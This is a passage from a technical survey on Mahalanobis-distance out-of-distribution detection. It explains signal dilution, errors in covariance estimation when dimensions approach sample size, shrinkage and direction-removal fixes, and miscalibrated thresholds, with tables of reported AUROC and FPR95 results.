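| Genomics | Convolutional network | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| Genomics | BERT, pretrained only | 0.485 | 0.604 |
| Genomics | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.559 | 0.720 |
| CLINC | BERT, pretrained only | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| CLINC | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ViT, pretrained only | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ViT, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 |
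| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ViT, fine-tuned | 0.999 | 0.988 |

The plain score was near chance on genomics with all three networks. The relative score gained 12 to 16 points, which is consistent with dilution, but Ren and colleagues did not repeat the direction-by-direction analysis on genomics. Dilution may explain only part of the failure, because the relative score reached only 0.720 at best. The classifier's top probability, a much simpler score, did as well as the relative score on the fine-tuned network.

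The plain score got worse on genomics as the convolutional network improved. Between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the plain score's AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative score's AUROC rose with accuracy and then levelled off. The plain score's AUROC also fell as BERT was fine-tuned, from a peak of 0.775 to 0.559. That peak is higher than the relative score's final 0.720, so the plain score at an early checkpoint would have been the better detector, though choosing that checkpoint would require OOD examples.

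Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on the image networks. It raised the plain score of the ViT on CIFAR-100 from 0.672 to 0.944, slightly above the relative score. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removed most of the features that don't help to tell categories apart, leaving little noise for the relative score to cancel. (They also list a second fine-tuned image network, BiT, on CIFAR-100, but its figures exactly repeat those of the pretrained version, so they probably reflect a copying error.)

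Dilution also affects densities that aren't Gaussian. When Ren and colleagues replaced both Gaussians with a normalising flow, a more flexible density model, the relative version still beat the plain one on CIFAR-100, by 0.783 to 0.761. Both scored lower than the relative version with Gaussians.

In larger tests, the relative score helps on near-OOD data for some datasets and networks but not all. Janiak and colleagues compared the two scores on 22 ImageNet networks. The relative score had a lower FPR95 for 17 networks on NINCO but a higher FPR95 for 17 on SSB-Hard, another near-OOD set. Its largest gains again came from networks without final training on ImageNet's thousand categories. For one version of the EVA02 transformer, it cut the average FPR95 over five datasets from 56.5% to 36.7%. But for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, it raised FPR95 from 33.8% to 41.4%.

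### Which directions carry the signal?

Whitening hurts detection when the informative directions have the largest variance, as the 120 informative directions did, because it divides the shift in those directions by a large variance and gives equal weight to hundreds of directions with little variance. It helps when the signal lies in directions where known data barely vary, because dividing by a small variance makes the shift easier to detect.

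Suppose that nine of 512 directions each have a variance of 40 and the other 503 each have a variance of 0.3, so the nine account for about 70% of the total variance. Suppose also that the OOD inputs are shifted by eight standard deviations along a single direction.

- If the shift is along a high-variance direction, Euclidean distance from the class mean detects it almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999. Mahalanobis distance manages only 0.91.
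- If the shift is along a low-variance direction, Mahalanobis distance still gets 0.91, but Euclidean distance falls to about 0.53. The shift adds only 19 to the squared distance, whose standard deviation among ID inputs is about 170.

Kamoi and Kobayashi detected house numbers better with the 503 lowest-variance directions of their CIFAR-10 network than with the nine highest-variance ones. A simple classifier was 94.1% accurate using only those nine, the same as with all 512, but 20.5% accurate using only the other 503. The house numbers varied more than the CIFAR-10 images even in directions that the network barely used to classify images.

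They inferred from this that the Mahalanobis score and the classifier's confidence rely on different information, so combining them should help. They added ODIN, a score based on the classifier's output probabilities, to the class-free Mahalanobis score. With a CIFAR-100 network and small ImageNet images not used for tuning, the AUROC was 0.682 for ODIN alone, 0.741 for the Mahalanobis score alone, and 0.863 for the combination.

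Ren and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CIFAR-100 and got the opposite result. Their AUROC fell as they removed the strongest directions and kept the weak ones. Differences in the OOD data probably explain much of the disagreement. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal activates features that the network learned for telling animals apart, and those features vary a lot in the known data. House numbers look so different from the CIFAR photographs that they also change features that normally vary little. But the two teams also used different networks and different known categories, so this explanation is a conjecture.

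Later methods treat low-variance directions in opposite ways. *ReMaD* (2026) discards them as noise, keeping just enough directions to explain 95% or 99% of the variance. *MaRS* (2026) applies full whitening to residuals from medical images because OOD deviations there, relative to the ID variance, were 1.64 times larger in low-variance directions than in high-variance ones.

In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that the Mahalanobis score detected red ink marks on skin photographs, which resemble the lesions, better than black or green ones, which don't. Directions with higher variance tended to distinguish the ink colours better (rank correlation 0.47). Anthony and colleagues suggest that whitening gives those directions too little weight, so even a large colour change adds little to the score. But when they removed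 the five most colour-sensitive directions, the detection gap between colours shrank. Removing a direction can't give it more weight, so those directions may instead have been adding misleading variation.

Janiak and colleagues show that which directions help detection also depends on the network. They recomputed FPR95 using only the strongest K eigen-directions, then only the weakest K, for many values of K. Some networks came close to their best result with a few strong directions, while others needed nearly all of them. One ViT, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection, got its best result mostly from the weak directions. They also found that large differences between ID and OOD averages don't guarantee good detection. One version of the BEiTv2 transformer had larger differences than another across many directions, but its FPR95 was no better. This agrees with the dilution formula,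 in which detection depends on the spread of the scores as well as on the shift.

No fixed cut-off suits every network and every kind of OOD data. Full whitening is a compromise that trades some accuracy on shifts in strong directions for some sensitivity to shifts in weak ones.

### When training removes the signal

Dilution matters only if OOD and known inputs differ in the embedding. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that training on a single-domain dataset can erase much of this difference. In such a dataset, all classes share one visual setting, such as microscope slides or satellite images. Features of that setting are the same for every class, so they don't help the network to classify. In a simple linear model trained with a penalty on large weights, the best solution ignores every input direction that carries no information about the label. An OOD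 input that differs from a known input only in those directions therefore gets the same embedding.

Yang and colleagues measured how many directions the variance is spread over using the effective rank, which equals k when the variance is spread equally over k directions. On six of eight single-domain datasets, the effective rank of a 2,048-dimensional embedding was close to the number of classes. The colon tissue dataset, for example, had six classes and an effective rank of 5.2. The two exceptions were datasets of rock and household-waste photographs, which vary more within each class.

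Their theorem concerns the nearest-neighbour score, which is the Euclidean distance from an embedding to its k-th closest training example. Let the class subspace be the span of the few strongest eigen-directions. The theorem and its proof need three conditions:

- ID and OOD embeddings both have little squared length outside the class subspace, at most τ² on average.
- The difference between ID and OOD inputs lies mostly in directions whose variance is far smaller than the largest variance.
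- Inside the class subspace, ID and OOD embeddings differ by at most a small amount ε.

The stated bound on the average gap between the two score distributions, after matching them as closely as possible, is ε + 4τ². But the proof supports only a bound proportional to τ, which is larger than τ² when τ is small. Suppose the known embeddings densely fill the class subspace, and each OOD embedding lies 0.1 outside it but otherwise matches a known one. The scores then differ by about 0.1, which exceeds the stated bound of 0.04.

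Even with the exponent corrected, the theorem would not prove that detection fails, because a small gap in distance hurts detection only if ID distances vary by at least as much. In this example, every OOD input scores higher than almost every ID input, so the AUROC is near 1 despite the tiny gap.

The theorem doesn't cover the Mahalanobis score, for which Yang and colleagues give a separate argument. Practitioners often add a constant γ to every eigenvalue of the covariance so that its inverse is stable. A deviation of 0.1 outside the class subspace then adds at most 0.01/γ to the score. That is a negligible 0.01 when γ = 1, but up to 100 when γ = 0.0001. The Mahalanobis score therefore fails for this reason only if γ is large enough to make such deviations negligible in both ID and OOD inputs.

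In the experiments, enough signal remained for whitening to help. OOD inputs had more squared length outside the class subspace than ID inputs in 38 of 40 tests. On images from entirely different domains, the Mahalanobis score averaged an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.874 for the nearest-neighbour score. On unseen classes from the same domain, both scores had an AUROC of about 0.72.

Yang and colleagues then trained the network to predict both the class and the parts of DINOv2's embedding that don't separate the classes. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose to 0.956 on other domains and 0.776 on unseen classes. DINOv2's own embeddings gave 0.996 on other domains but only 0.623 on unseen classes, so a detector for both kinds of OOD data needs the directions that separate the classes as well as those that don't.

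### Predicting detection from the known data alone

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the ID embeddings that would predict how well Mahalanobis detection works on a network, and settled on the product of two numbers.

The first is the local intrinsic dimensionality, m, which estimates how many directions the data occupy around a typical point. In m dimensions, the number of neighbours within a given distance grows as the m-th power of that distance. If $r_j$ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, we can estimate m from the 50 nearest:

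$$m(z)=-\left[\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\log\frac{r_j}{r_{50}}\right]^{-1}$$

and average over the dataset. When neighbours lie at nearly equal distances, m is high.

The second is the within-class spectral slope, s. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the tied covariance's eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest. A slope of −0.005, for example, means that the variance halves about every 139 directions. A steeper slope means that fewer directions hold most of the variation within classes.

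Networks with a lower product m|s| tended to have a lower FPR95. Janiak and colleagues found a strong correlation, with a magnitude of about 0.85, but they chose this product after comparing many candidate measures on about two dozen ImageNet networks, so the correlation needs to be tested on new networks.

They explain the role of the slope by writing the score as the squared length of the deviation times a stretch factor, which depends on how the deviation is divided among the directions. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and another 0.01. A deviation of length one along the first scores 1. Moving just 5% of its squared length to the second raises the score to 0.95 + 5 = 5.95. With a steep slope, such small differences can make ID scores vary widely.

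If the Gaussian fit were perfect, ID scores would have variance 2d whatever the eigenvalues, so the slope would matter only by changing the size of the whitened shift r. If the product predicts performance because of the extra variation in ID scores, that relationship reflects departures from the Gaussian model as well as dilution.

The same product guides an adjustable version of the normalisation that Müller and Hein proposed. Each embedding z becomes

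$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}$$

which keeps its direction and changes its length to $\lVert z\rVert^{1-\beta}$. With β = 0 nothing changes, and with β = 1 every embedding has length one. Two embeddings of lengths 10 and 20 get lengths of about 3.2 and 4.5 with β = 0.5. With β = −1 they get 100 and 400, and with β = 2 they get 0.1 and 0.05, so the longer one becomes the shorter. After rescaling, one fits the means and covariance again.

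To choose β without OOD data, Janiak and colleagues compute m|s| for values of β from −2 to 2. They pick the interior value at which this product differs most from the average of its values at the two ends. The product usually peaks there, even though a lower product goes with better detection across networks. They acknowledge that the comparison between networks needn't predict the best β within one, so one shouldn't simply minimise the product.

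The table shows the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score, averaged over five OOD datasets, for four of their networks and for all 21 in their comparison.

| Network | β = 0 | β = 1 | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| ViT-B, CLIP, ImageNet-12k then ImageNet | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| EVA02-B, fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k | 56.5% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
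| EVA02-L, ImageNet-22k then ImageNet | 37.0% | 37.8% | 40.2% |
| Average of 21 networks | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |

The rule avoided most of the harm that full normalisation does to the first network, but it did worse than either fixed setting on the large EVA02. It beat both fixed settings on 10 of the 21 networks, and its average gain over β = 1 was only 0.4 points. On the twelve networks in Janiak and colleagues' main results, the gain was 0.7 points. Near-OOD FPR95 on those networks fell from 59.0% to 57.8%, so the detector still accepted more than half of the near-OOD images.

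## What happens when there are too few examples for the dimension

The dilution formula assumes that we know the covariance exactly. In practice we estimate it from n examples, and the estimate can be poor even when n is in the thousands. Its accuracy depends on the ratio of dimensions to examples, g = d/n.

### Counting the unknowns

A covariance matrix has d variances and d(d − 1)/2 covariances, or about d²/2 unknowns in total. When d = 2,000, there are 2,001,000 unknowns. A sample of 5,000 embeddings contains 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million numbers, or about five per unknown. When the number of embeddings equals d, there are only about two numbers per unknown.

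If n is below d, the estimated covariance is singular. The deviations of n examples from their mean add up to zero, so they span at most n − 1 directions, or at most n − C if each example is measured from the mean of its own class, with C classes. The estimated variance is exactly zero in every direction perpendicular to these, so the Mahalanobis score would require dividing by zero. A common workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which computes the score within the spanned directions and ignores the others.

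The pseudo-inverse still produces scores, but those of the fitted examples are meaningless. *High dimensionality* (2019) proves that once d is at least n − 1, all fitted points lie at the same whitened distance from their mean, whatever the data. For example, 60 embeddings with 768 dimensions, fitted with a single mean, all score exactly 59. We therefore can't use these scores to estimate how far a familiar input normally lies from the mean.

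### Why small eigenvalues come out too small

The covariance estimate is unreliable long before it becomes singular. *Effect of High Dimension* (Bai and Saranadasa, 1996) explains that even when the true variance is 1 in every direction, the estimated eigenvalues of a large matrix spread out between $(1-\sqrt g)^2$ and $(1+\sqrt g)^2$, where $g$ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. With $g = 0.4$, they range from 0.135 to 2.67. Even with ten examples per dimension ($g = 0.1$), they range from 0.47 to 1.73.

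The spread comes from how the eigen-directions are defined. Ledoit and Wolf (2004) prove in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* that no other choice of perpendicular axes gives more widely dispersed variances. The last eigen-direction is the one in which these particular examples vary least. With thousands of dimensions, the sample will vary little in some direction by chance, but new examples will vary there by the normal amount.

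Inverting the matrix magnifies this error. Dividing by 0.135 multiplies a squared deviation by 7.4, when the correct factor is 1. Dividing by 2.67 multiplies it by 0.37, which doesn't compensate because the average of 1/λ is larger than 1 when the average of λ is 1. So the directions whose variances are most underestimated contribute far too much to the score.

### The cost when n is larger than d

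Let S be the estimated covariance. The scores of the n fitted examples, each measured from its own class mean, sum to n times the trace of $S^{-1}S$, which is nd, so their average is exactly d.

A new example from the same source scores higher, because it didn't help to shape S. Each fitted example stretches the estimated covariance towards itself, which lowers its own score. If an example scores m, leaving it out of the covariance raises its score to

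$$\frac{m}{1-m/n}$$

(This keeps the divisor n in the covariance and ignores the small change in the mean.) A typical fitted example has m close to d, so a typical held-out example has a score of about d/(1 − g). With d = 2,000 and n = 5,000, the average score is 2,000 for fitted examples and about 3,333 for held-out ones.

To find the effect on AUROC, we also need the spread of the held-out scores. We can whiten everything by the true covariance first, since this changes no score. For a given S, the score of a new ID input then has mean $\mathrm{tr}(S^{-1})$ and variance $2\,\mathrm{tr}(S^{-2})$. From the limits that Bai and Saranadasa derive for large d and n,

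$$\mathrm{tr}(S^{-1})\approx\frac{d}{1-g},\qquad \mathrm{tr}(S^{-2})\approx\frac{d}{(1-g)^3}$$

For OOD inputs shifted by a whitened distance r, as before, the mean score is higher by r²/(1 − g), and the difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score has variance (4d + 4r²)/(1 − g)³. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives

$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{1-g}\;\frac{r^2}{\sqrt{4d+4r^2}}\right)$$

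This is the dilution formula with its argument multiplied by √(1 − g). Estimating the covariance increases the average gap between OOD and ID scores, but it increases the noise more. Bai and Saranadasa found the same factor in Hotelling's test, a classical test of whether two groups have the same mean. That test loses power because it also inverts an estimated covariance.

For a shift of r = 8 with d = 2,000 and n = 5,000, the argument falls from 0.704 to 0.546 and the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.71.

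The loss doesn't depend on the true eigenvalues, because we can always whiten by the true covariance first. If an embedding has 2,000 directions and nearly all of its variance is in ten of them, the loss is as large as if the variance were spread evenly across all 2,000, unless the other directions have exactly zero variance or we remove them.

### Checking the formula against simulations

In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated this problem. They drew n training points and n test points from the same Gaussian, with unit variance in every direction, and fitted a mean and covariance to the training points. The test points lay further from the fitted model than the training points did, and the gap grew with the dimension. A robust covariance estimator, designed to resist outliers, widened the gap,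 even with more than five examples per dimension.

They then added OOD points, shifted by r = 8 in 2,000 dimensions. The results did not differ significantly between shifts along one axis, half of the axes and all of them, as expected when every direction has the same variance. They measured how far apart two groups were by dividing the difference between the groups' mean distances by its standard error.

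The derivation above predicts these statistics. If each group has n points, the separation between OOD and test points should be √n times the argument of Φ. The gap between test and training points also depends on the variance of the fitted scores, which is about 2d(1 − g), and on whether the distances are squared. The predictions in the table use unsquared distances.

| n | g | OOD vs test, predicted | OOD vs test, reported | Test vs training, predicted | Test vs training, reported |
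|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 39 | 39 | 708 | 708 |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 95 | 95 | 331 | 330 |
| 50,000 | 0.04 | 154 | 154 | 204 | 204 |

With 5,000 examples, the separation between new familiar points and the training points was 708, about eighteen times the separation between OOD points and new familiar points (39).

Most of the rise from 39 to 154 comes from the larger test groups, which shrink the standard error. Maciejewski and colleagues take the rise as evidence that a larger training set improves detection, but the predicted AUROC increases only from 0.71 to 0.755, and an exact covariance would give 0.76. For this shift, dilution harms detection more than estimation error does.

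They also report that OOD points are clearly distinguishable only at distances above 62 with 5,000 examples, and above 50 with 20,000. But the two fitted models use different units of distance. In true standard deviations, the required shifts are about 17.5 and 15.8, so the improvement is modest. At r = 32, they found that estimation error no longer mattered, which is consistent with the formula, which gives an AUROC above 0.999 even for 5,000 examples.

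Correlated features made detection much easier. When 1,000 of the 2,000 features had pairwise correlations of 0.5 in the known data but none in the OOD data, the separation for n = 20,000 rose from 95 to 1,278. The correlations reduce the known data's variance to 0.5 in 999 directions, while the OOD data have a variance of 1 there. This difference alone adds about 999 to the average squared distance before the inflation by 1/(1 − g), compared with the 64 that the shift adds in the uncorrelated case.

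In another simulation, Maciejewski and colleagues used two known classes with a tied covariance. With 1,000 training examples per class and 2,000 dimensions, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 0.5, as the formula predicts, since g = 1 makes its argument zero. With 10,000 examples per class, its AUROC rose to nearly that of the local outlier factor, which compares the density of stored examples around an input with the density around its neighbours.

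The local outlier factor had an AUROC above 0.8 with either sample size. Not needing a covariance estimate can't fully explain its lead over the Mahalanobis score, which would reach only about 0.76 even with the exact covariance. Euclidean distance to the class means would have been a more informative comparison, because the true covariance in this simulation is the identity, which makes Euclidean distance the same as the Mahalanobis score with the true covariance instead of an estimate.

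### When n is smaller than d

Detection can improve again as n falls below d. If the true variance is the same in every direction and we use the pseudo-inverse, a similar calculation replaces √(1 − g) with √(g − 1)/g. This factor is zero at g = 1, rises to 0.5 at g = 2, and then falls again. With r = 8 and d = 2,000, the AUROC is 0.5 for 2,000 examples but about 0.64 for 1,000, so discarding half of the data would help. The pseudo-inverse does worst near n = d because the estimated covariance then has many tiny nonzero eigenvalues. With fewer examples, more eigenvalues are exactly zero, and the pseudo-inverse ignores those directions.

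### Mixed results on CIFAR

Maciejewski and colleagues also tested real embeddings from a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 (d = 2,048) and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100 (d = 1,664). They compared Euclidean distance, a diagonal covariance for each class, a tied covariance, a full covariance for each class, and the local outlier factor. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Known data, then OOD data | Euclidean | Diagonal | Tied | Full, per class | Local outlier factor |
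|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 0.988 | 0.946 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.930 | 0.866 | 0.911 | 0.893 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.859 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100, random noise | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.752 | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.813 | 0.835 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.657 | 0.694 | 0.734 |

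No method was best everywhere. Estimation error can't explain the pattern, because it should hurt the per-class covariances far more than the tied one. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so g is 0.41 for each class and 0.04 for the tied covariance. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, which makes every per-class covariance singular. Yet the per-class version beat the tied version on near-OOD data for both networks. The tied version came last on both near-OOD tests despite having enough examples, which suggests the cause is the wrong shape or dilution.

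### Pooling the classes or dropping the correlations

The most common fix is to use a tied covariance, which pools the examples from all classes. With C equally large classes, pooling multiplies n by C. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images in each of a thousand categories, so with d = 1,024, pooling reduces d/n from 0.8 to 0.0008. A shortage of examples therefore does not explain the failures of the tied Mahalanobis score on ImageNet networks.

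A covariance pooled across classes may describe none of them well. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019), Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues kept enough directions to explain 99.5% of the variance. This removed up to 90% of the dimensions and left enough data to fit a separate covariance to each class. In an inner layer of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the separate covariances raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.511 to 0.781, but in the layer nearest the output, the pooled covariance was slightly better, at 0.772 against 0.752.

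A diagonal covariance has only d unknowns, so it needs far fewer examples. But it ignores correlations, so it can miss an input whose features are individually normal but occur in an unusual combination. In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) looked for defects in photographs of manufactured objects and materials. Using features from one layer of an EfficientNet, they got an AUROC of 0.851 with a diagonal covariance and 0.967 with a full covariance stabilised by shrinkage.

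### Shrinkage

Shrinkage blends the estimated covariance S with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\rho)\,S+\rho\,\bar\lambda I,\qquad \bar\lambda=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{d}$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is the average eigenvalue and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The eigenvectors stay the same, but each eigenvalue λ becomes $(1-\rho)\lambda+\rho\bar\lambda$. This moves every eigenvalue toward the average, and none can be zero if ρ is positive. In the example with true variances of 1 and g = 0.4, setting ρ = 0.1 raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0.135 to 0.22. Inversion then multiplies a squared deviation in that direction by 4.5 instead of 7.4.

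Ledoit and Wolf derive the value of ρ that minimises the expected squared error of the blended matrix. Let b² be the expected squared error of S, and a² the squared distance from the true covariance to the true average variance times the identity. Then

$$\rho=\frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

The identity gets more weight when the sample covariance is noisier. The true covariance is unknown, but a² and b² can be estimated from the data. If the true variances are all equal, a² is zero and ρ is 1, so the score becomes Euclidean distance up to a constant factor.

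Shrinkage is now routine. *CLASP* (2026) adds a small multiple of the identity to the Ledoit–Wolf estimate, and *SABRE* (2026) uses a similar estimate in every Mahalanobis detector it compares.

However, Ledoit and Wolf's formula minimises the squared error of the covariance, while the detector uses its inverse. Because errors in the largest eigenvalues dominate that squared error, the formula can leave errors in the smallest ones, which affect the inverse most. Suppose the average variance is 1 and one direction has a true variance of 0.001. A shift of ten standard deviations in that direction should add 100 to the squared distance. With ρ = 0.1, shrinkage raises the estimated variance there to about 0.1, so the same shift adds only 1, which can hide an OOD input that differs only in that direction. *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) derives a different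 eigenvalue correction, designed for estimating the distance itself from noisy data.

### Detecting unknown requests from a few examples

*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023) isolates the effect of the covariance on real embeddings. It studies chatbots that must recognise requests outside their supported categories, or intents, after seeing only five or ten examples of each intent. The chatbots use 768-dimensional embeddings from the language network RoBERTa.

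In one experiment, a network was trained on 60 examples, five per intent, from a dataset called ROSTD. With the covariance estimated from the same 60 examples, the AUROC was 0.850. Estimating the covariance from about 30,000 examples instead, without retraining the network, raised the AUROC to 0.989. So the embeddings already separated familiar from unfamiliar requests, and the lower score came from the poor covariance estimate. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples, although a covariance estimated from 400 examples in 768 dimensions is still singular.

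A real operator wouldn't have the 30,000 examples, so Talur and colleagues tested several corrections that need only the original examples. The table gives the AUROC with the uncorrected covariance (using a pseudo-inverse where necessary), a diagonal covariance, and shrinkage with ρ fixed at 0.1. The last column gives the AUROC of the classifier's top probability, which uses no covariance.

| Dataset | Examples | Uncorrected | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Top probability |
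|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.930 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.893 |
| ROSTD, 3 broad intents | 30 | 0.872 | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.946 |
| SNIPS | 50 | 0.853 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.893 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.921 |
| ROSTD | 120 | 0.944 | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.953 |
| CLINC | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.941 |
| CLINC | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.953 |

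Shrinkage helped most with the fewest examples and made no difference with 1,500. On ROSTD with 60 examples, it recovered about two thirds of the improvement that the 30,000 examples had given. Choosing ρ by the Ledoit–Wolf method gave results within about 0.001 of those from the fixed value. A diagonal covariance did almost as well, which suggests that correlations estimated from so few examples added little.

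On CLINC, with 750 examples for 768 dimensions, the pseudo-inverse should be near its worst, yet the uncorrected score reached an AUROC of 0.943. The formula for n below d assumes equal true variances, which real embeddings don't have, so it can't reliably predict AUROC in that range.

### Removing directions

Another repair is to keep only k eigen-directions, which reduces the ratio from d/n to about k/n. *ReMaD* keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues and chooses k without any OOD data. It starts with enough directions to explain 95% of the within-class variance. If the smallest eigenvalue among them is less than 1% of the largest, it adds directions until they explain 99%.

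The tests covered three image networks pretrained to match images with text, four known datasets, and near- and far-OOD data for each dataset. Removing directions gave a higher AUROC than both the full Mahalanobis score and Euclidean distance in 22 of the 24 combinations, tied in one and did worse in one. On ImageNet, its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than the full score's, and the largest gain was from 0.828 to 0.906. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of breast-cancer microscope images, the average gain was 0.004.

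The gains were largest on ImageNet, the dataset with the most examples. It has over a million training images for at most 768 dimensions, so estimation error is negligible and the improvement suggests that dilution was the problem instead.

Removing weak directions can also remove the signal. When Rippel and colleagues dropped the directions that explained the last 1% of the variance, the AUROC on manufacturing defects fell from 0.967 to 0.934. Dropping the last 5% reduced it to 0.871. When they kept only the directions that explained the last 1%, the AUROC was 0.961. Keeping only the last 0.01% left about 16 of the 272 dimensions and still gave 0.896.

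### Letting classes share information

A hierarchical model is a compromise between a tied covariance, which all classes share, and a separate covariance for each class. In Linderman and colleagues' version, each class has its own covariance, but a prior distribution pulls it towards the tied one. Fitting the model estimates the strength of this pull from the data. The result can range from the tied covariance, when the pull is very strong, to independent estimates, when it is very weak.

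Linderman and colleagues had reason to give each class its own covariance, because in a vision transformer with 768-dimensional embeddings, the covariances of ImageNet classes differed more than sampling noise would produce. But a thousand full covariances have about 295 million unknowns, compared with about 295,000 for a single covariance shared by all classes and 768,000 for a thousand diagonal ones. They therefore also tried diagonal versions, including a coupled one that gives each class an overall scale factor. They included this factor because they found that a class with above-average variance in one dimension tends to have it in most others too.

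The table gives the AUROC of these models and of the relative Mahalanobis score.

| Model | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.924 | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Hierarchical, full | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.707 | 0.863 |
| Hierarchical, diagonal | 0.891 | 0.909 | 0.806 | 0.909 |
| Hierarchical, coupled diagonal | 0.883 | 0.907 | 0.810 | 0.907 |

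The full model was the best of the four on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class and 512 dimensions. On ImageNet, with about 1,280 images per class and 768 dimensions, it was by far the worst. Linderman and colleagues suspected overfitting, so they refitted the models with fewer dimensions. The full model stopped improving at about 128 dimensions, while the diagonal models did considerably better, especially on near-OOD data. They also suggest that the prior may be part of the problem, because a single number sets how strongly it pulls in every direction. Sharing information doesn't remove the need for data. On ImageNet, the simpler diagonal models gained only about 0.01 on near-OOD data and lost about 0.02 on far-OOD data.

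### Why a threshold from the fitting data rejects familiar inputs

An operator might fit the detector to all the known data and choose the threshold that accepts 95% of them. This threshold is too low because new familiar inputs score higher than fitted ones. With d = 2,000 and n = 5,000, the threshold would be about 2,080, while new familiar inputs average 3,333 with a standard deviation of 136, so the detector would reject practically all of them.

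The table shows how this error changes with n when d = 2,000. The last column is the share of new familiar inputs that the detector rejects, which should be 5%.

| Examples | g | Mean score of new familiar inputs | AUROC for r = 8 | Familiar inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.8 | 10,000 | 0.624 | practically all |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 3,333 | 0.707 | practically all |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 2,222 | 0.748 | 95% |
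| 50,000 | 0.04 | 2,083 | 0.755 | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 2,004 | 0.759 | 6% |

With 50,000 examples, the AUROC is within 0.005 of its best possible value, but the detector still rejects 39% of ID inputs. AUROC computed on held-out data doesn't reflect this error because it depends only on how the scores of new ID and OOD inputs rank against each other, and the inflation multiplies both sets of scores by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. FPR95 doesn't reflect the error either if its threshold is set on held-out ID data.

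Using the fitted examples as the ID test set would be worse. With 5,000 examples, the detector would separate them almost perfectly from new inputs of the same kind, so its AUROC would be near 1 even if the "OOD" data came from the same distribution.

A threshold from the chi-square distribution has the same problem, because that distribution assumes a known covariance. Rippel and colleagues used it to set thresholds that should have rejected 0.3% of normal images. With one small network, the detector rejected 99.8% of them. Adding altered copies of the training images to the training set lowered the rate to 13.5%. A larger network had a better AUROC, 0.971 against 0.932, but rejected 44.7% of normal images even with the altered copies. Departures from the Gaussian shape may also have contributed to these errors.

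Multiplying new scores by 1 − g corrects the average inflation. *Geometric sensitivity of random matrix results* (2011) gives similar closed-form corrections for linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that also inverts an estimated covariance. One can also set the threshold without extra data by applying the formula m/(1 − m/n) to each fitted score and using the results.

But these corrections treat the embeddings as fixed, and the network has usually trained on the same examples used to estimate the covariance. In the CIFAR tests by Maciejewski and colleagues, test images were farther from their class means than training images were, even in Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance. For the CIFAR-10 network, the average separation statistic was 8.9 for Euclidean distance, 8.8 for the tied Mahalanobis distance and 40.1 for the per-class version. Training had evidently pulled the training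 images closer to their class means. The threshold should therefore be set on familiar inputs that were not used to train the network or estimate the covariance.

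## Why kernel density estimates degenerate in high dimension

A kernel density estimate can follow clusters of any shape, and its simplest form doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix. But it needs enough stored examples near every point where it estimates the density. In hundreds of dimensions no dataset is large enough, so the score behaves like one of two much simpler distances.

### How fast the error falls

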